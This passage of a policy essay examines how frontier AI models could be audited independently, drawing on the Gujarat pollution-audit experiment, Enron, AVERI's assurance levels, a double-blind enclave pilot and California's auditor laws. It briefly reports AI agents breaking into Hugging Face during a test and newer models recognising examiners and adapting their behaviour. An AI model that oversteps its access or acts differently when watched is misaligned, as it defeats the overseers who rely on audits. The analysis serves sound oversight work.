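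These remedies work better against theft than against the loss of commercial secrets. An examiner who never copies a file may still learn how a company trains its models, and a contract that stops her from telling a competitor can also stop her from telling the public. METR had this problem when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence. If tests run on the developer's servers, the company may also see them and can then train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

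Some requests for internal data would let an examiner reconstruct part of the model, so a developer will sometimes be right to refuse. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over these requests. A secure enclave, which isolates a computation so that neither side can see the other's material, could reduce the need for trust, and the nonprofit AVERI has piloted one. But Charnock and colleagues warn that such tools must become easier to operate and more efficient at large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale.

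### Researchers without an invitation

None of this helps researchers whom no company has invited. They normally have the same access as any customer, and may lose even that. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited much of the testing that reveals safety flaws, such as attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The companies wrote these terms to stop misuse but made no clear exception for research.

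The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced existing images. Researchers also feared lawsuits under American laws against hacking and breaking digital locks.

Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers respond to the risks of testing AI models by sharing their findings only with close contacts or choosing less sensitive subjects. Many prefer models with downloadable weights, which they can test on their own computers without risking an account, though closed products may have far more users. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. They acknowledge that it excludes people the risks had already deterred, so it may understate the problem.

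The paper asks companies for two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The second is a technical safe harbour, under which the company would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. An open letter supporting both requests accompanied the paper.

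Criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues have a good answer to this for the legal commitment, which protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules. The technical commitment is harder to design. A company that sees someone asking for help with a weapon has to decide quickly whether to block the account, and if it wrongly leaves a criminal's account open, a later appeal can't undo the mistake. They suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, though this would help academics more than independent artists.

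A second proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and many of the same researchers, recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes to receive the reports, and a way to share them with every developer the flaws might affect. Sharing the reports matters because a method that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, and a researcher who reports it to one company has no easy way to warn the rest.

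Companies and governments have granted parts of these requests. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been that prosecutors shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy concerns security flaws, and it's unclear whether a biased or abusive answer counts as one. It also doesn't stop companies from suing. After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. At the time, Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. California's SB 53 omits the legal protection that the state's experts had recommended.

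## The Gujarat experiment: who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with excellent access may still have reasons to report what the client wants. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well the alternatives to client payment work. In one of the few experiments on the question, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how factories in the Indian state of Gujarat got their pollution auditors, then had other people repeat the auditors' measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

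### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants that were likely to pollute heavily to file an environmental audit every year with the state's Pollution Control Board. An audit firm visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and chimney gases, and reported the readings. Under the ordinary system, the plant chose and paid the firm.

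The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants and auditors told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Manufacturers asked the court to abolish the audits because the board did nothing with them, but they lost.

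### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to file this type of audit. Of these, 233 randomly chosen plants entered a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central pool paid every auditor 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

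Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants in the old system. The auditors there had no warning, so the economists could see how those auditors behaved when they expected nobody to check.

### What the auditors reported and what the plants emitted

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for small particles in boiler smoke. In the repeat measurements, 59% of plants exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors had apparently invented figures that complied with the law without looking too good.

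The table shows by how many percentage points the auditors overstated the share of readings within the legal limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Water pollutants | 27.3 | 10.7 |
| Air pollutants | 31.1 | −3.4 |

False reports of compliance therefore fell from about 29% of readings to about 5%. The negative figure for air means auditors reported slightly more violations than the repeat measurements showed, probably by chance.

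Some audit firms worked in both systems at once. The economists found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant in the new system than in the old one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

The effect on pollution was smaller and less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was lower than at the others by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the economists capped the highest readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published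 by J-PAL, the economists' research network, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollution, which makes the effect on air sound firmer than it was.

The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in under 10% of cases where the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where it exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

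Gujarat adopted a version of the new system statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits might shrink over a longer period, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have required more plants than the two regions had.

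The economists also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Auditors who are paid more but not checked can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Repeat measurements have less effect if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the tests.

The reward for accuracy probably helped. The pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the reward began, while reports in the old system hardly changed. But the economists didn't assign the reward at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

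The experiment therefore only weakly supports an AI scheme that copies just the central pool. If developers still chose their auditors, or nobody repeated the tests, the scheme would lack parts that may have been essential in Gujarat.

### From waste water to AI models

Pollution is unusually easy to check. The law sets a limit for each pollutant, and a second person can sample the same pipe with the same equipment a few days later. Some claims about AI can be checked in a similar way. If an auditor reports how often Heron refuses to help with a cyberattack, another examiner can send the same requests to the same version of the model. The Gujarat package might work well for such claims.

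Many AI risks have no agreed measure. If competent examiners can give the same model very different scores, as in the cheating tests by Slater and colleagues, a bonus for matching a second examiner would reward auditors for guessing her score, whether or not it is right.

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) argues that developers should select their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. The Gujarat experiment suggests that even this is too permissive. The plants' auditors had a standard procedure for measuring familiar pollutants, yet many filed false readings. Because the procedure was standard, the false readings were easy to detect once someone checked. Where no such test exists, a lenient AI auditor may never be caught, so it matters more that the developer neither chooses nor pays the auditor.

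The small number of outside AI evaluators is another obstacle. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. If only two or three organisations can test a model for a particular danger, choosing among them at random adds little protection. It could also waste expertise, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer works. Financial auditors have the same problem, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year.

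The Gujarat reforms also depended on a regulator with the power to punish plants. It had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. An honest report on an AI model will change less if no authority can act on it. A payment pool also would not give an examiner access to the model's internal workings. METR refuses developers' money but still has to negotiate that access.

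### When the client pays

The best-known warning about client fees is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting. Andersen helped design some of the transactions that kept liabilities off Enron's books, then audited them. In March 2001, it removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron work at Enron's request. The former chairman of Enron's audit committee told senators that auditors who admitted they weren't independent "would not last very long".

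The Enron case doesn't prove that the fees bought Andersen's silence. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) recorded that Enron's internal inquiry found Andersen had failed in its duties, and that Andersen accused the company's leaders of trying to shift the blame. Credit ratings provide more systematic evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Accenture is in a similar position to that agency because it has other business with Anthropic.

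### A levy on the industry

After Enron, Congress limited auditors' other business with their clients and created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect and discipline audit firms. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory levy. The levy is $306 million for 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*.

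But American companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, had wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. The United States funded the equivalent of Gujarat's repeat measurements but left the client relationship largely unchanged. Compulsory rotation might not have been enough, since Gujarat's old system already had a three-year limit.

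A levy protects an examiner from losing its income when it offends one company, but someone still has to set the amount. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains that the SEC must approve the PCAOB's budget and levy every year. The levy fell by 18% in 2026. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the levy "functions as a tax" on those who pay it, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. The cut may be meant only to save money, but a government that wanted weaker audits could use the same power to reduce the levy.

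*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a levy to pay for the AI examinations themselves. A law would make developers contribute to a fund, and the fund's administrator would choose the evaluator. A developer could object only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. The evaluator would be paid for completing the agreed work, whatever the result. The fund would also reserve money for other people to repeat tests. This is close to the Gujarat package, without the bonus for accuracy. Most of the institutions it needs don't exist yet.

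A British financial rule may be easier to copy. The Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to review a bank or other firm and make the firm pay. This takes the choice of reviewer away from the firm without requiring a fund, which might suit an industry with only a few large developers.

### Public money and donations

Public funding removes the developer's financial influence over the examiner but exposes the examiner to political decisions. Britain's AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and was much larger than the nonprofits. Kalkar and colleagues add that pay limits can make it hard for public bodies to compete for staff. They would also prefer that developers, rather than taxpayers, pay for checking the products that developers profit from.

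Philanthropy can pay for work that no developer or government wants, though an evaluator may come to depend on one donor. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, publishes a list of its funding. *Our Funding* includes $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in October 2026 and $451,000 from another fund the same month. The list lets readers consider whether Epoch AI's largest donor might influence its work.

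When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, in November 2024, readers didn't know who had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch AI was to withhold. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced a record score with its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying.

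The dispute became public in January 2025, when critics called the arrangement "manipulative and disgraceful", a phrase Meyer (2025) used in the headline of a *Fortune* newsletter. OpenAI had access to the solutions, but that doesn't show it misused them. One commenter on the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* wanted a binding written promise about the data instead of "some fuzzy verbal agreement".

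Epoch AI was free to test any company's models and publish the results, so the main failure was secrecy. It promised to disclose sponsorship and data access in future. Disclosure lets readers treat a result with caution, but checking the score required a test whose answers OpenAI couldn't see. The 50 withheld solutions served that purpose, much as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat.

### Insurers

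An insurer that covers a developer's losses has its own reason to want an accurate audit, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural clients for auditors, although two of their many co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company and may stand to benefit from the idea. The paper doesn't recommend a particular way of paying auditors, because there is too little evidence.

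Insurers' incentives are strongest for harms that lead to claims, such as a data breach at a customer. They are weaker for a catastrophe, because an insurer owes nothing beyond the policy limit and may exclude AI risks altogether. Insurers could therefore pay for many useful audits and still have little reason to fund research into the dangers that most worry governments.

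## AVERI: levels of assurance and a test that kept both sides' secrets

An insurer that relies on an audit needs to know how much the auditor checked. "An outside firm found no serious problems" could describe three weeks of questioning a model or three years of work inside the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Like the levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues, they cover what an evaluator can see, but they also cover how long the audit lasts and how far the auditor has to trust the company.

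The lead author, Miles Brundage, worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years. Alongside the paper, he launched a nonprofit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. Six of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, evaluators that would gain influence if developers had to give auditors access.

### The four levels

| Level | What auditors examine | Access | Duration | What a reader may conclude |
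|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | One AI system and the decisions about it | Several versions of the model through a programming interface, with its written reasoning; some internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Standard tests found no glaring problem, if the company's statements are true |
| 2: moderate | One or more systems, and the company's wider practices | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, records of past incidents, staff interviews | Months at least | The company did what it says in the areas sampled, unless it is actively deceiving the auditors |
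| 3: high | Potentially everything the company does | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety, any relevant employee | Several years | The conclusion is very likely true, though a sophisticated deception could still succeed |
| 4: very high | Everything, including the computer chips and buildings | Full access for several independent teams, tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Continuous | The conclusion holds even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat |

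A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that Heron, an imaginary model, can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But she could easily have missed an ability that takes skill to bring out. At level 2 she would also repeat some of the developer's own tests, which could reveal whether it had published only its best results. She probably wouldn't detect a secret training run until level 3. Brundage and colleagues think level 4 might one day be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

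They described level 1 as the peak of existing practice, and counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach it. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they expected level 2 to be possible by mid-2026.

METR's later work doesn't fit the scale neatly. The Frontier Risk Report looked at how four whole companies used AI internally, which is more than level 1 requires, but it covered only one month and relied heavily on information from the companies. At OpenAI, the investigators had only six days but collected unusually complete evidence about one event. The scale seems better suited to planned audits than to incident investigations.

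By the paper's very rough estimates, a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. Even the highest figure is small beside the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest in its partnership with Accenture over five years. A shortage of auditors and techniques is therefore a bigger obstacle than the price.

### Why a clean report on one model can mislead

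Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because an accurate audit of one model can still misjudge the danger. Suppose Heron passes. Its developer may also have an internal version that the auditors never saw, with fewer safeguards and permission to change the company's own software. An engineer may relax one of the public version's filters a week after the audit. A customer may build Heron into a program that carries out a harmful task as a series of innocent-looking steps. And however well the developer guards its website, a thief who steals poorly protected weights can run a copy of Heron with no safeguards. At least two frontier developers have already had research stolen.

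Internal use deserves particular attention because a company may never release some of its dangerous models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so even an accurate audit of its public products could have missed the danger. The paper therefore recommends that auditors study a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Interviews might reveal, for example, that managers routinely approve exceptions to a safety rule that looks strict on paper.

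However, a broader audit needs a broader standard, and the paper acknowledges that existing laws contain few such standards. Most require a developer to have a safety policy but specify little about its contents, so an auditor could spend months inside a company and still produce only a thorough compliance audit. Readers might also take a verdict on the whole company as a certificate of safety, which Cotra thinks the science cannot yet support.

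### What the highest level lacks

The paper calls level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible for now. It suggests that, with enough investment, level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but it labels both dates uncertain.

The main problem is proving that nothing is missing. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safeguard in seconds. To detect secret models, auditors could compare the total computing a company's chips can do with the work it has declared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chips can perform 10²⁷ operations in three months and the developer accounts for 95% of them. The missing 5% is 5 × 10²⁵, half the amount that brings a model under California's SB 53. The auditors could rule out a secret model large enough to fall under the law if it was trained within that quarter, but not if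 it was trained over two such quarters. They would also need "proof of training", a way to verify which computation produced a given model, which researchers are still developing.

Auditors must also be able to check claims about secret information without seeing the information itself. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a mathematical statement about its private data while revealing nothing else. A developer could in principle use one to show that a model has a certain property without revealing the weights, but the method is still too inefficient to use on a large scale.

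At level 4, auditors would watch the company continuously. The paper suggests data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction, so that a data centre could report what its chips are doing without giving attackers a way in. Auditors would also take some chips apart to look for tampering. Other proposals are much simpler, such as paying rewards to employees who report hidden computing, or placing auditors permanently inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants.

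### Where the auditors would come from

An audit team needs to understand AI, security and company governance, and sometimes a specialist field such as biological weapons. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that the team should mirror the developer's own staff, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Few people have all these skills, and AI companies can offer them a lot of money.

Brundage's answer is to combine specialists. Interviewed for *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), he described "dream teams" with members from an accounting firm, a cybersecurity company, a safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. A lead auditor would coordinate them and take responsibility for the result. Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation system, with basic training for everyone and extra qualifications in fields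 such as biosecurity. They would offer extra training to university researchers, including graduate students, who already have many of the necessary technical skills. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work and learn on the job.

Many of the best-qualified people own shares in an AI company. The paper would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. This is a compromise, because a member with shares may be the only one on the team who understands a particular test.

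Legal risk could also reduce the supply of auditors. A small firm might refuse to audit a dangerous model if an honest report could lower the developer's share price and lead it to sue. The paper recommends limited protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warns against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

Governments could make the shortage worse by requiring audits faster than the profession can grow, since auditors would cut corners to meet the demand. The paper recommends regular public reports on how many audits the profession can carry out and how good those audits are. It also recommends an oversight body for AI auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American financial auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

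### Who pays for AVERI

AVERI doesn't plan to sell audits. Brundage told Kahn that it is a think tank and isn't trying to win large companies as customers, though it runs pilot projects. By its launch, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff and two years of work.

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists the organization's funders, which include Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, Fathom, several individuals and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer with a commercial interest in audits. No donor provides more than half the money.

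According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits for using their models. Its six acceptable providers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AVERI also takes donations from the developers' current and former employees below executive level, whereas METR takes none from current employees. Those employees may want more scrutiny of their employers, as Brundage says, but some presumably also own shares. AVERI took no payment for its 2026 pilot with Google DeepMind.

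### Secret questions for a secret model

The pilot addressed a problem that affects most outside tests. An evaluator who sends questions to a company's model also shows them to the company, which could train its next model on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test material in roughly half of 31 models. The company can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator can't check. If the company gives the evaluator the model's weights instead, it risks losing its most valuable property.

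A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. The chip also uses a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave closes.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind, AVERI and their partners used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI brought questions from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety test from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. No model had processed these questions, which covered subjects such as cyberattacks, weapons and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

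Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, while the evaluator prepares her questions and the code that processes the answers. One side then starts the enclave and pays for it, which gives that side the power to switch it off but no other special power. Both sides request the chip's signed fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprint of the agreed software. If someone had added a program to copy the questions, the fingerprints wouldn't match. When the two sides' programs must work closely together, they can exchange dummy versions to practise on.

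They then upload the real weights, questions and code through encrypted connections. Each side reads the other's code, which may have passages blacked out to protect trade secrets. A program checks that the hidden passages use only approved operations, such as adding numbers, which can't send data out of the enclave. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the answers to whichever side they agreed on. In the AILuminate test, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves.

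### What the pilot established about secrecy

The pilot showed that two organisations would put real secrets into the same enclave. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried an earlier version in 2024, but only with public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. That trial used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the software for both the trial and the pilot.

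Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, and say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the technology does.

Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states without qualification that Google can't see the evaluator's questions. But according to the technical report, an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. Intel and Nvidia made the protected chips, but Google, which wasn't supposed to see the questions, owned both the cloud and the model. Google's services also signed and verified the report containing the fingerprint, and outsiders couldn't rebuild Google's operating system exactly to check its fingerprint.

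The code review was also incomplete. Running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI couldn't inspect or automatically check all of Google's code. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. It still had to trust Google on points that the method is meant to settle by cryptography, though none of this suggests that Google read the questions. Using another company's cloud and verification service would reduce AVERI's dependence on Google.

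### A small model and an unproven test

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on a single Nvidia chip. The largest models have more than a trillion parameters and need many chips, so evaluators would have to link many enclaves securely. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's newer equipment also encrypts the links between chips, and with the right settings a protected model runs almost as fast as an unprotected one. But nobody in the pilot tested a model that large.

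Keeping a question secret also doesn't make it a good measure of danger. Secrecy can stop a developer from training on the test, but a model may still recognise the test. The technical report gives no safety scores for Gemini, so the pilot is evidence about confidentiality, not Gemini's safety.

The enclave's fingerprint also does not establish that the model inside is the one customers use, so level 2 auditors have to check this separately. The evaluators in the pilot saw only Gemini's answers, so their test alone could support a level 1 conclusion at most. The same technology might eventually let outsiders study a model's internal workings without taking a copy, which would be much more useful at the higher levels.

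An enclave can't settle who owns a test either. It wouldn't have prevented the dispute over FrontierMath, because OpenAI was entitled to see the problems it had commissioned.

### The industry's narrower account

AI developers describe a smaller role for outsiders. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but don't replace it, and it doesn't cover auditing or legal compliance. It describes developers bringing in assessors "where appropriate", at a time and depth that suit the model and the risk.

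Within those limits, the industry body's advice is sensible. Assessors can repeat a company's tests, which sometimes reveals a scoring error or a result that changes with small differences in wording. They can also check whether a test measures the right thing. A hacking exercise, for example, may measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real network.

The Frontier Model Forum thinks that checking a few of the developer's results may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that models close to one may need independent tests as well. This would save scarce experts for the cases that matter most. But the developer's own tests normally determine how close a model is. If those tests underestimate how close Heron is, the developer will also conclude that Heron needs little outside examination. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their methods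 and widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected, which gives them a better chance of catching such a mistake.

According to both accounts, few organisations can do this work and technical standards are immature. The industry body adds that assessors design their studies so differently that their results are hard to compare. Assurance levels would help readers compare how thorough audits were, but they wouldn't make the tests more alike.

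### Whether auditors can keep up

Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, which is less time than a level 1 audit takes. They would attach conditions to each conclusion, such as the exact version of the model and its safeguards, and downgrade it automatically after an important change. Auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year and examine each major release, and software would check for smaller changes in between.

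Better monitoring won't help if the tests stop working. Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised who they were talking to, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. An auditor therefore has less warning that a model is adapting its behaviour to her. Chiodo recommends sampling what models do when they don't expect an examiner. Steinhardt replied that this can't reveal new problems before they happen, and said of the difficulty, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

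Automatic downgrading has its own difficulty, because nobody has agreed how large a change should cancel an audit. If every update counts, a developer that changes its model weekly will almost never have a valid audit, but the relaxed filter on Heron will go unnoticed until the next audit if only major releases count.

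## Licensed private verifiers in California and in Congress

AVERI's levels grade audits but don't determine who is qualified to carry them out. Under a model that has won support in several American legislatures, a government would approve private verifiers and set the outcome they must check for. The verifiers would work out how to test for it.

Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a form of this in 2019 and called it "regulatory markets". The government would set a goal, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed the goal. Fathom, a nonprofit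 that works with Hadfield, promotes a version in which independent verification organizations (IVOs) assess AI systems and report what they find.

Suppose the government decides that no AI model may substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. One verifier might watch novices attempt laboratory tasks with help from Heron, the imaginary model. Another might question a version of Heron with its safeguards removed. Either verifier could switch to a better test if one appeared, without waiting for a new law.

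This flexibility is one of the main arguments for the model. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI warned that technical requirements in a statute may be obsolete before anyone applies them. The other main argument is expertise. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield writes that the best independent testing comes from a few small groups, such as METR, which depend on the access they can negotiate. She thinks a licensed market would attract investment and skilled people.

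Governments can also pay for experts, which weakens the argument about expertise. The federal proposal that Hadfield supports would let the Commerce Department's AI centre pay technical staff above the normal federal scale.

### SB 813: approval without an obligation

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. SB 813 creates a system for approving independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

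SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for approving verifiers and the procedures for suspending or removing them, and to publish the requirements and criteria online. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature.

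An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it would assess. A verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

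The agency's removal procedures must take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and failure to follow appropriate standards. The law doesn't specify which of these should lead to a verifier losing its approval. Verifiers must also report every year on their methods and on any changes in their funding that affect their independence. They can redact trade secrets from these reports if they explain why.

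SB 813 leaves out an essential part of Hadfield's model, which is that the state sets the outcome. Each verifier instead proposes its own measures of risk, so two approved verifiers could apply different standards of acceptable risk to Heron and reach opposite conclusions.

Using a verifier is also voluntary, and the law states that it doesn't require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing or releasing an AI system. The committee's analysis helps explain why. Legislators had already removed audit requirements from SB 53 and from three other bills, on health care and companion chatbots. Business groups opposing AB 1405 had called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and complained that it had no standards or professional discipline. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a system for deciding who could perform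 them.

Building that system first is a reasonable answer to the objection, and it could make it easier to pass a law requiring audits later. A voluntary scheme, though, depends on developers choosing to hire approved verifiers. Some might do so to reassure business clients or an insurer, but one with something to hide can decline.

### AB 1405: a register of auditors

AB 1405 is closer to ordinary professional regulation. It bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. StateScoop reports that the bill also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

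AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) preserves the bill as it stood in March 2026, six months before Newsom signed it, so the details may have changed. In that version, auditors had to register before conducting their first audit required by state law. They had to pay a fee, list the types of system they would audit and describe their procedures in enough detail for an outsider to judge them. Members of the public could report an auditor's misconduct to the state.

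The independence rules in the March text were stricter than SB 813's. An auditor couldn't have any financial interest in the client apart from the fee. She couldn't audit a company that had employed her in the previous 12 months, or take a job with a client within 12 months of finishing its audit.

The audit report had to state the audit's scope, aims and results, with supporting evidence. It also had to explain what the company could do to comply with state law and meet recognised industry standards, and each auditor had to sign it. The bill prohibited deliberate misstatements of important facts and required auditors to keep their records for ten years.

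However, the auditor had to give this report only to the company. She could disclose confidential information if the company agreed in writing, a court ordered it or a regulator made an official inquiry, and in a few other cases, such as consulting another registered auditor. An auditor who found that Heron's safeguards didn't work could therefore tell the state if asked, but had no general right to warn it or the public. The audit would still help a company that wanted to fix the problem, but outsiders would need another law to make the results public.

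### The liability protection that disappeared

An early version of SB 813 offered developers a much stronger reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care.

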